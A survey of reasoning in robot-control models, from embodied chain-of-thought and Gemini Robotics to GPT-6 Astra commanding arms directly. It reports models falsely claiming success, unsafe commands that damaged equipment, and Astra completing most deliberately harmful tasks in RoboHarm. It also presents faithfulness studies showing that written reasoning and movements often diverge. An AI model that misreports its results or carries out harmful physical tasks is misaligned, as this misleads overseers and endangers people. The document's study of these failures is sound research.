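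Several models took the request "Please put all the objects away into the shelf" literally and tried to pick up the television. The simulator blocked the attempt, and the models went on to put away the right things. A stronger robot in a real living room would not have had that protection. The models either lacked knowledge of what people keep on shelves or failed to apply it when interpreting "all".

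The models often recovered from refused actions without help, for example by choosing another shelf when one was full. But sometimes a model planned its next steps as if it had recovered when it hadn't. DeepSeek reported success in every run, including about 75 swaps that had failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen also falsely reported success. Some runs never started because the model kept responding that the task was already done, and the team counted a failure after ten such responses. These errors occurred even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

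The errors then carried over into the robot's memory. After each run, the system stored the report, labelled with the model's own verdict, for the agent to consult on similar tasks. Past reports reduced tool calls, but their effect on success was inconclusive. With Qwen, success on the swap fell slightly as memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that failures labelled as successes caused the drop. They propose that a person or a separate model check each verdict before the robot stores it.

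## Reasoning trained into robot models, 2024–2026

The planners described so far chose commands, and separate software moved the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movements itself. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations to output a movement from a camera image and an instruction. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs each movement as seven tokens, each representing one number in the command to the arm, rounded to one of 256 values.

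Prompting a VLA to think step by step helps much less than prompting a chatbot to do so. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) give several reasons. The language models inside open VLAs are small. OpenVLA's has 7 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues had found that models of that size wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. The robot demonstrations pair images with movements and contain no reasoning, and after training on them OpenVLA can no longer hold an ordinary conversation. Even a good list of subtasks doesn't include the location of the object the robot has to grasp.

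### Writing down the plan and the pixels

Zawalski and colleagues therefore trained a VLA to reason. Their method, Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT), makes the model write six things before it writes a movement. For a robot that has to put a carrot in a red bowl, they might be:

1. *Task:* put the carrot in the red bowl.
2. *Plan:* move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it.
3. *Subtask:* the robot has grasped the carrot, so now it should move to the bowl.
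4. *Move:* the bowl is to the right of the robot, so move right.
5. *Gripper:* the gripper's position in the image, in pixels.
6. *Objects:* the name of each object and the pixel coordinates of a box around it.

ReAct's prompted thoughts had much the same content as the second and third items. The last three items link the reasoning to what the camera shows.

Existing robot recordings lacked such reasoning, so the team had other AI models write it. They used BridgeData V2, which contains 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm. One model described each scene, and an object detector drew the boxes. A program turned the arm's motion over the next four time steps into a phrase such as "move left", and two image models located the gripper. Google's Gemini 1.0 then received the instruction, scene description and movements, and wrote a matching plan and current subtask. The pipeline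 labelled more than 2.5 million moments in seven days.

These labels explain movements a person had already made. A model trained on them learns to produce matching explanations and movements, but it may not learn to use the explanation to choose the movement.

The team compared ECoT with OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning, running each model for 314 trials on a real robot arm. Many of the tasks involved objects or instructions missing from the training data. RT-2-X, a Google model about seven times larger, was trained on additional robot data.

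| Model | Usual camera angle | New camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Reasoning about subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| RT-2-X | 47% | 48% |
| Full ECoT | 66% | 64% |

Reasoning about subtasks alone helped with the new camera angle but made no clear difference with the usual one. Adding reasoning about movements and positions raised success by another 16 to 18 points. The largest gains came on requests that the robot had to interpret, such as "put the edible object in the bowl", where success rose from 25% to 88% with the usual camera angle. Success on requests with negation, such as "pick up any object that is not yellow", rose only from 33% to 42%, compared with 58% for RT-2-X. SayCan had also struggled with negation.

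ECoT's reasoning slows the robot because the model generates about 350 tokens for each movement, compared with seven for OpenVLA. Zawalski and colleagues made it 24% faster by keeping the plan and other high-level parts of the reasoning fixed for five movements. Running two copies of the model, one updating the plan while the other moved the arm, made it 40% faster but needed twice the computing power. Neither change lowered success in a small test of 25 trials.

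*Fast ECoT* (2025) goes further by writing all the parts at once. In ordinary ECoT, each part depends on the parts before it, so the model has to finish the plan before it starts on the subtask. *Fast ECoT* instead gives each part the current image and the reasoning from the previous time step. The movement therefore follows from reasoning that is one step old, which is probably harmless while an arm crosses a table but riskier when a cup slips.

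### Correcting a robot by editing its reasoning

Written reasoning also lets people see why a robot failed. In one run, a robot had to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. Its reasoning showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, so the mistake was in recognition rather than grasping.

Zawalski and colleagues then let a person interrupt each run once, with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot used the new version for its next five movements. On the hardest tasks, this raised the success rate from 32% to 80%.

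Part of that gain comes from a person telling the robot the answer. The team therefore had ChatGPT add the person's remark to the instructions for OpenVLA and RT-2-X, and neither improved as much. ECoT's written steps seem to have made the correction more effective. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although in their experience the reasoning and the movements usually agreed.

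### One model to plan and another to move

A VLA has to be fast, which limits how large it can be and how much text it can generate. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a system that divides the work between two models. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER for embodied reasoning), handles dialogue with the user, searches the web, breaks the task into steps and detects when each step is complete. Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA, turns each step into movements.

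If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast and send the VLA the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA then generates short thoughts before it moves, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and then perhaps "move the gripper to the left". Google calls this kind of model a thinking VLA. In one run, a humanoid robot packing a bag dropped a water bottle from its right hand, and the bottle landed near its left. The model's next thought was to pick the bottle up with the left hand.

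In tests on real robots, switching on the VLA's thinking substantially improved progress on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. The progress measure gives credit for partly finished tasks. Because the team compared the same model with and without its written thoughts, the results are evidence that the text matters while the robot works. However, a model trained to write before moving may also do badly without the text because it has had less practice acting that way.

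The planner made a larger difference. On eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules and putting a desk back as it was, the thinking VLA alone scored at most 44% on progress. With the planner, the score was often near 80%. The team also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the planner, and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
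|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the improvement. The VLA's own failures also fell, although it was the same VLA in both columns, perhaps because it received clearer instructions. The planner was the weakest part until Google trained it specifically for robots. (By 2026 some general-purpose models could outscore VLAs by commanding robots directly.)

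### Watching the task as it happens

Google released the next major version of the planner on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, list its main advances as video understanding, tool use and cooperation between robots. It still can't move a robot by itself. According to Google's documentation page *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, it accepts text, images, video and audio but produces only text, so it has to call a VLA or other control software.

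Huxiu's *Google发布Gemini Robotics ER 2预览版，开放具身推理模型API* (2026) describes ER 2 as a move from relatively static planning to a continuous loop, in which the model uses video to estimate how much of the task is done while the robot carries it out. ER 2 can also divide a job among several robots. A planner that tracks progress could avoid false reports of success like those that Shaji and colleagues found.

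The published figures measure how well the model finds a particular moment in a video, such as when a container is full. The newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained* (2026) gives an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds, at four times the speed of the previous generation. That error is too large to support the newsletter's claim that a robot can know exactly when to stop pouring coffee, because pouring for a second too long will flood a small cup. It matters much less for judging whether a drawer has closed. Huxiu also lists delays, invented facts and errors in spatial positions among the preview's limitations, and notes that Google had not published complete test data.

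Alongside the same generation of models, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a safety test for planners. It measures whether a planner can refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. The ability to predict whether a task is possible was rare in the formal planning tests. Google updated its VLA again in November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) describes the updated model as more dexterous, more reliable and safer.

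### Explaining why the next action is right

ECoT's labels mostly describe what the robot is doing and where things are. *ARC*, a 2026 method from an anonymous team (unrelated to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles), trains on short explanations of why the next action is right. Each explanation has seven parts: the current state, a cause, a possible consequence, the intended effect, the action, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. For the carton of milk, an explanation might read: "The fridge is closed and the milk is inside. Reaching now would hit the door. Opening it gives access to the milk. Pull the handle and avoid the shelf beside it. The task is not complete."

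The team automatically labelled about 75,000 existing demonstrations, with explanations for 1.2 million video frames, and collected no new robot data. They then fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world-action model, which learns to predict both how a scene will change and the robot's actions.

The training for π0.5 also included explanations that contradict the demonstrated action, and applied a counterfactual margin loss to these examples. Losses of this type generally push a model to separate a true pairing from a false one by at least a set amount. The aim is to stop the model from producing the right movement regardless of the explanation, which the ECoT training did nothing to prevent.

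The two standard benchmarks, RoboLab-120 and MolmoSpaces, gave the following success rates.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 | π0.5 | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| RoboLab-120 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| MolmoSpaces | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 39.0% | 57.6% |

The team calls these tests zero-shot, meaning the models had no training on the benchmark tasks. ARC also made the models less dependent on detailed instructions. As the wording became vaguer, the ARC versions' performance dropped less than that of the original models.

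Gains were much larger on tasks chosen because they require reasoning. On RoboLab-Reasoning-50, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy rose from 11.0% to 61.0%. On real robots, π0.5 rose from 9.5% to 91.7% without further training for the hardware. The ARC team plans to publish RoboLab-Reasoning-50 along with its code, so it probably designed the test with this kind of method in mind. The original models also scored only about 10%, so they could hardly do these tasks. For ordinary tasks, the gains of 12 to 19 points in the table are the better guide.

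These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the ARC models also had extra training and use a separate vision-language model at run time. That model writes the explanations in the background, about once a second in the team's example. The robot carries out 15 movements a second, in groups of 15, using the latest explanation that has passed a check. Writing the explanations in the background solves the speed problem that held ECoT back, but it makes the robot depend on a second model.

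A fairer baseline is the same model fine-tuned on instructions alone. On the version of RoboLab-120 with specific instructions, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with ARC matched that baseline's score after less than a quarter as many training updates, and it kept improving. The explanations therefore helped beyond the effect of the extra training. Other teams have tested directly, on other models, whether the benefit comes from what the model learned from the explanations or from the text it receives while the robot moves.

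### Training with reasoning and then leaving it out

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, proposed three explanations for ECoT's gains. Learning to write the reasoning might teach the model to notice useful features of the scene. The reasoning might make training easier by breaking a hard problem into simpler ones. Or the extra tokens might give the model more computation before it acts.

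To separate these, the team trained several versions of the same model. For one, they left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the model could act without it, and it skipped the reasoning at run time. Another learned to write reasoning first and movements afterwards, but wrote only movements at run time. A third received filler tokens, much like the dots that Wei and colleagues had tried on arithmetic. The simulated tests used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tabletop tasks, with 13,500 attempts per version. The real-arm tests totalled 444 attempts across four versions.

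| Version | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Filler tokens | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |
| Learned reasoning first, wrote none at run time | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Learned both together, skipped reasoning at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full ECoT, reasoning at run time | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, the nine-point gain came entirely from training with reasoning, not from writing it out at run time. On the real arm, training alone brought 10 to 19 points of the 27-point gain, and writing the reasoning at run time brought the rest. Chen and colleagues suspect the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the model had memorised the reasoning and no longer needed to write it. On the real arm, the version that skipped its reasoning picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often, mistakes that writing out a bounding box or movement could plausibly prevent.

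The filler tokens made performance slightly worse, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. The versions without run-time reasoning chose three or four movements a second, while full ECoT chose about one. For a narrow set of familiar tasks, a developer therefore has little reason to use run-time reasoning.

### Falsifying the reasoning

A stronger test changes the text after the model writes it and before it chooses a movement. This is easy to do with DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that alternates between writing a short passage of reasoning and generating ten movements.

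Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapped object names in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from words. Each row covers 600 attempts.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
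|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct, inserted by the team | 59.3% |

The reasoning clearly influences the robot. Wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 21 points, and correct ones raised it by 48 points when the instruction was wrong. The team predicted before the test that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points.

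However, correct reasoning also contains the name of the right object, so in this test it works much like a second copy of the instruction. The result shows that the model uses the names in the text, but not that working through the steps improves the movements. On the other three LIBERO sets, where the scene or a fixed pattern determines more of the task, wrong objects in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points.

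Other models depend more on their reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment on GraspVLA in which the researchers paired each piece of reasoning with an instruction for a different task. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA under a wider range of changes using LIBERO-Plus, which alters the lighting and textures and adds distracting objects. They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text.

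| Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Reversed claims about what the gripper holds | 87% |
| Wrong objects | 87% |
| Reversed actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. With 100 episodes, an effect of several points could have gone unnoticed, so the result for wrong objects conflicts less with Trinh and colleagues' findings than it first appears, especially since the tasks differ. But a model that used its reasoning to decide when to close its gripper should do much worse when "grasp" is replaced with "release". In a separate comparison, *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) removed DeepThinkVLA's reasoning while adding noise to its camera images. With the noise, reasoning improved performance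 by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's text with the gripper's physical movements. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved the stated way 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and barely moved in the remaining 76% of cases. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, for example if the gripper was still on its way to the object. When the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

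Every kind of edit to the text, including gibberish, still changed the gripper commands in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited passages, but the changes had no clear relation to the meaning of the edit. The team then trained a separate model to detect and repair faulty reasoning as DeepThinkVLA wrote it. The share of correct claims about what the gripper held rose from 69% to 90%, but task success over 1,509 episodes did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

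The same repair method did help a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight, and the car kept going. With corrected text, the car slowed to a stop. Over 300 difficult simulated drives, the repairs cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%, and the car slowed more after statements about braking. Over all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was too small to distinguish from chance.

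Written reasoning can therefore control a robot's movements, but training a model to produce it doesn't ensure that it will. This matters for anyone who plans to supervise a robot by reading its reasoning. Correcting a false statement in the driving model's reasoning would often change what the car did, whereas DeepThinkVLA's gripper could carry on as before even after its reasoning was corrected. The weak link is more surprising because DeepThinkVLA was trained with reinforcement learning partly to tie its movements more closely to its reasoning. ARC's contradictory explanations are another attempt to build that link, and a simple way to test whether they worked would be to falsify the explanations given to an ARC-trained robot.

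## General-purpose models commanding robots directly, 2026

The robot models described so far learned to move from recorded demonstrations, and their developers added reasoning afterwards. In September 2026 several groups instead started with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which already reasons before it answers, and had it specify in numbers where a robot's gripper should go. SayCan's language model had only picked skills by name, while other software moved the arm. Within weeks of its release on 3 September, Astra had ranked above 40 specialised robot models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of tasks for a two-armed robot.

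### One gripper position at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, set two conditions for their test. No trained robot model could stand between the language model and the arms, and nobody could train the language model further for the tasks. Each turn then went as follows:

1. The model receives images from three cameras, the position, tilt and opening of both grippers, and the number of steps left.
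2. It names a target for one or both grippers and adds a short note on what it sees and why it wants this movement.
3. Ordinary software rejects targets that the arm can't reach. For the rest, it works out the joint movements and carries them out.
4. The next observation reports how far the gripper ended up from the target.

Fourteen numbers describe the two grippers, and a command can change any of them. To reach down for a cup, the model might set the right gripper's height to 0.80 metres and leave the other 13 unchanged. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from ordinary pictures. There is no "pick up" command, because that would solve part of the task for it. The program keeps every earlier note in the prompt but only the two latest sets of pictures. This is close to ReAct, except that the actions are coordinates instead of text commands such as "take knife 1".

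Zhang and colleagues call the test zero-shot. The prompt contained no demonstrations and the team did no fine-tuning, though OpenAI's original training may have included robot data. The prompt did include a short guide to each task, with a description and the stages that earn partial credit. The robot models on the leaderboard did not receive this guide.

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 simulated runs, 50 on each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks. DM0.5, the best public robot model, had a success rate of 19.3%. With the same harness as Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of runs and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result.

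| Task group | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average of the groups | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead comes from the Open and Generalization groups, and it did worse than DM0.5 on the other three. In the Open group, the robot has to follow a written or pictured request, and RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations of these tasks for the robot models to learn from.

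The differences on individual tasks are much larger. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of runs, while every robot model succeeded in less than 1%. In a Mahjong task that requires the robot to match an opponent's tile, Astra could pick the correct tile from its own set but didn't complete the task in any of its 50 runs. The best robot model completed it in 90% of runs. Astra also knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block and missed objects on a moving conveyor.

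The lead had ended by 12 October. A newer robot model, Awomo-0.5, had reached 29.6% on RoboDojo, and an agent system called PhysicalRSI had reached 31.4%.

### Studying demonstrations and getting more time

Astra may score low on precise tasks because it can't do them or because it runs out of time. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* by changing two conditions on RoboDojo and 11 other benchmarks.

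First, the team let Astra study recorded demonstrations before the test, ten for each RoboDojo task that had them. Astra used these to write what the team calls a knowledge package, containing instructions, reference movements, selected pictures, recovery procedures and small Python programs. The team then froze the package and started every test run in a new session with a copy of it. The model's weights stayed the same. This isn't zero-shot in either sense, since the model had examples of the task and had worked through them beforehand.

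Second, they raised the limit on how long the robot could move, which is normally between 8 and 76 seconds in RoboDojo. A run that hadn't finished by then continued from where it was, up to ten times the limit, with anything the robot had knocked over left in place.

| Task group | Standard limit | Ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 15.0% | 87.5% |
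| Long tasks | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Open | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| All 42 tasks | 27.6% | 81.9% |

The table covers 210 runs, five per task. About three quarters of the runs that were unfinished at the standard limit went on to succeed, and the Precision group gained most. Astra could often detect a miss and try again, but the standard limit had been cutting those attempts off. The rise from 27.6% to 81.9% therefore mostly measures how well Astra recovers from its own mistakes. The robot models' published scores all come from the standard limit, so the rise doesn't show that Astra is three times as good as they are. At that limit, Astra with demonstrations scored slightly below Awomo-0.5.

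The effect of demonstrations is harder to judge. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, adding one to the prompt lowered Astra's success rate over 340 matched runs from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that fitted only the demonstration's layout, or that it already understood the tasks but lacked precision. Cai and colleagues gave Astra ten demonstrations and time to turn them into general instructions and code, which would help it avoid copying positions that don't fit a new layout.

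SIMPLE, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, provides the cleanest comparison because the same harness ran with and without the package. At the standard limit, the package raised successes from 85 to 109 of 120 runs. On a subset of 80 runs with ten times the limit, Astra succeeded 79 times both with and without it. Demonstrations helped Astra succeed sooner on these tasks, but it could also succeed by trial and error. On RoboDojo's Open tasks, Astra used a package written from demonstrations of other tasks and succeeded in six of 40 runs (15%) at the standard limit. Zhang and colleagues had reached 31% without demonstrations. The harnesses differ and 40 runs are few, but the package clearly didn't transfer well.

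### Who moves the arm

Pairing Astra with a VLA can also make up for its imprecise movements. Cai and colleagues used π0.5, fine-tuned on RoboDojo, and compared several ways of dividing the work between the two models. Most rows in the table cover three runs of each task at the standard limit. The row for Astra with demonstrations is the 27.6% result from above, averaged over task groups instead of tasks.

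| Arrangement | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra writes subgoals, VLA carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra reviews every action the VLA proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| Astra reviews four proposed actions at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
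| Astra reviews proposals, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

The second row is the traditional arrangement, in which a language model plans and a robot model executes. It did no better than the VLA alone, since a better subgoal doesn't help a VLA that can't reach it. In the review arrangements, the VLA proposes a series of joint movements, and software converts them into gripper positions. Astra then accepts, changes or rejects them before the arm moves, so it can stop a bad grasp, which it can't do after handing over a subgoal. Checking four actions at a time used about a third as many tokens as checking each one and worked at least as well.

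A team at the robot company Galbot found the same on a smaller scale in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). From the same 50 starting positions on ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded 13 times alone and 24 times when it reviewed a fine-tuned π0.5. When reviewing, it supplied or corrected only 14% of the steps and left the rest to the VLA.

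But the VLA helps only if it has been trained on the tasks. RoboLab is a benchmark with no training data, so π0.5 had only its general training. On ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up objects and putting them somewhere, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 runs alone and 46 with π0.5's proposals, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18. These tasks were easier than average for Astra, which scored 57.1% on RoboLab as a whole in tests by Cai and colleagues. That is still higher than the best specialised model in their comparison, which scored 42.9%, and the two robot models that the ARC team had trained on explanations.

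The form of the commands mattered as much as the division of labour. Astra's RoboDojo success fell from 15.6% to 9.7% when it had to give joint angles instead of gripper positions. On BEHAVIOR, success rose from 1% to 37% when Cai and colleagues switched from joint angles to gripper positions. Astra needs software to convert gripper positions into joint angles, much as GPT-3 in 2022 needed a translator from household sentences to admissible actions.

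Cai and colleagues also gave particular jobs to separate copies of the model. A copy that judged the result of each movement and advised whether to continue, adjust or retry raised success from 15.6% to 24.7%. One that divided the task into subgoals raised it to 19.4%. With 126 runs per version, chance could explain part of the first gain and all of the second. Both results are consistent with *Embo-Harness*, where a separate planning call didn't help.

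### Mistakes about whether the task is done

A model that recovers by retrying has to detect whether each attempt succeeded. Cai and colleagues watched the failed runs and found that Astra often went wrong at this step, even with extra time.

In one simulated task, the robot had to hang mugs on pegs. Astra saw the handle overlap the peg in the head camera's image and concluded that the mug was hanging. The peg wasn't through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. Two objects can overlap in an image while one is well in front of the other, so a single image can't show whether the mug is hanging. Astra could have checked from a second camera or loosened its grip slightly to see whether the mug stayed up. It made a similar check in another task, where it gripped a pair of glasses from the side and lifted them a little to test the grasp before folding them.

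In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that all four pieces formed the required rectangle but also noted that the run hadn't ended, which meant that the simulator hadn't registered the puzzle as solved. It kept moving the pieces and pulled them apart. It had detected an error but couldn't identify the misplaced piece. The Galbot Team describes a run in which Astra reported success while an egg that should have stood upright was lying on its side. Astra made the same kind of false report that Shaji and colleagues had found in the models of 2025, despite having cameras and far better control of the arm.

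Some mistakes can't be undone, however many steps remain. In one run, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid, and Astra stood it up and went on pouring. In another, the robot had already put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand when Astra went back to straighten one earcup. Astra pulled the headphones off, and time ran out before it could hang them up again.

### Real robots

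On a physical robot, nobody can reset the room or stop time while the model computes. Cai and colleagues tested Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid, usually allowing an hour per attempt. A person judged each result and held an emergency stop.

The tests included no demonstrations, so they are zero-shot in the GPT-3 paper's sense, and nobody trained Astra on the tasks or the robots. But people did write down what each robot could do, including joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and on some robots they added advice such as where to grip an object. This help made a large difference on a robot with five-fingered hands, where Astra failed all three attempts when it had to write its own grasping code but picked up a toy three times out of three with grasps that a person had written.

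The results depended on the task much more than on the robot:

- *Picking up and placing rigid objects* worked in 17 of 18 attempts.
- *Folding cloth* with one of the single arms worked in two of four.
- *Finding things with a wheeled robot* worked in nine of 23.
- *Inserting a plug* failed in all 11 attempts, on three different robots.

A two-armed robot completed all 14 attempts at 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt, but it tried most of the tasks only once.

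In simulation, Astra plugged in a charger in all five runs when it had demonstrations and ten times the standard limit. It failed all 50 runs by Zhang and colleagues, which provided neither. The real plug tests had no demonstrations and left little room for repeated attempts. On one arm, two of three trials ended when a collision set off a fault that Astra could not clear. In a flower-collecting task, an overheated joint in the robot's torso ended both attempts. In simulation, motors don't overheat and touching a table with the gripper doesn't trigger a protective stop.

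The camera views also limit what the model can do. One single-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but its wrist camera pointed down the stem and didn't show the opening, and it dropped the flower beside the vase. With two arms, Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the opening and put the flower in. Demonstrations rarely contain this behaviour, because a person steering a robot usually watches the scene directly. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulation, although their prompt had suggested using the idle arm's camera.

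Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra kept giving unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Cai and colleagues also cite a study called RoboHarm, in which Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful tasks with a robot arm and refused only two.

### A kitchen that keeps running

RoboDojo and most other simulators pause while the model plans its next move, as Portal did for Astra. Cai and colleagues built a simulated flat where time continues while the model plans, and food cooks and burns. They gave Astra requests such as making breakfast, without demonstrations, and published several failures in detail.

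In one, Astra opened the fridge to store some milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes, from 300 to 765 seconds into the run. This is the same latent failure as in the cup-of-milk example, though Astra is a far more capable model. The fridge was closed by the end of the run, so a test that compares the final state with the goal would not have caught this failure either.

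In another run, Astra watched an egg through the head camera and decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision was correct for the image Astra had seen, but the egg kept cooking during the eight seconds Astra took to decide. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg had charred. A third run shows a gap in physical planning. Astra held the fridge door open with one arm and tried to reach the bacon with the other, but the robot was standing where the door blocked its free arm. When it let go of the door to reach in, the door swung shut.

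These runs are few, and the team chose them to illustrate problems, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

### Calling skills and practising first

Astra can also command robots in the older way, by choosing from ready-made skills. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had it control a real Unitree G1 humanoid using skills for walking to a place, picking up and putting down objects, opening a drawer, and taking something out of a drawer. The team questioned whether a VLA was still needed between the language model and the skills, and left it out.

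The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, with Astra choosing where to stop and look. Astra used the camera images and laser scans to build a three-dimensional copy of the room in a simulator, which later served as its memory of where things were. A person then said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of sight in a drawer. Astra found the drawer in its stored images, and the robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a spoiled carton. When a skill failed, the model received the result and could choose again.

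Unlike SayCan, HomeBody doesn't start from a list of known locations, and it reports each skill's result afterwards instead of scoring its chance of success beforehand. Huh and colleagues used no training data from the kitchen, which makes the test zero-shot in the older sense, although the robot had toured the room first. The test covered only two requests in one kitchen, which is too few to show how reliable HomeBody is.

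The newest large comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), covers ten tasks on a simulated G1, including playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model wrote and ran code to control the robot. It had five practice runs per task, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms and details. The test falls between the usual categories because the models saw no demonstrations and had no further training, but had practised the tasks, much as Voyager built up skills in Minecraft.

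| Model | Successful runs out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano, on the abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart. The difference between Fable and Sol is too small to mean much. All the models walked to their goal without moving a package that stood in the room. Across all the models, only five of 90 attempts to load the dishwasher succeeded, and no model got every item of laundry into the washing machine. The models did best on tasks that require an answer and then a simple movement, which agrees with Astra's profile on RoboDojo.

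### How much the reasoning contributes

Astra is a reasoning model, but there is little evidence that its reasoning explains its success with robots. Zhang and colleagues ran every model at medium reasoning effort. On RoboDojo, Cai and colleagues varied the commands, the VLA, the demonstrations and the helper copies, but not the amount of reasoning. How much reasoning contributed to the results on that benchmark is therefore unknown.

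Two studies allow a rough comparison of Astra's reasoning-effort settings on LIBERO-PRO, a set of tabletop tasks with altered scenes. Astra scored 98.3% at maximum effort in the test by Cai and colleagues, and 92.6% at low effort in an earlier study. The gap was widest on the longest tasks, where Astra scored 97% and 90% on two kinds of alteration at maximum effort, and 85% and 72% at low effort. But the two harnesses differed in other ways, including their notes and tools. Another study, Ditto-Bench, examines reasoning effort in tasks with a lot of physical contact. Results from one kind of test may not hold in another. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's effort setting made a large difference with one harness and almost none with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning.

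Zhang and colleagues also tested Astra on eight pick-up problems it could solve, while interfering with its view or its movements. It still solved six with the camera images mirrored left to right, four with the direction of its coordinates reversed, and three with each movement thrown off by about 10 centimetres. In one of the mirrored runs, Astra wrote that the right arm was the one beside the scissors, and then switched arms. In one of the reversed runs, it noted that it had forward and back the wrong way round.

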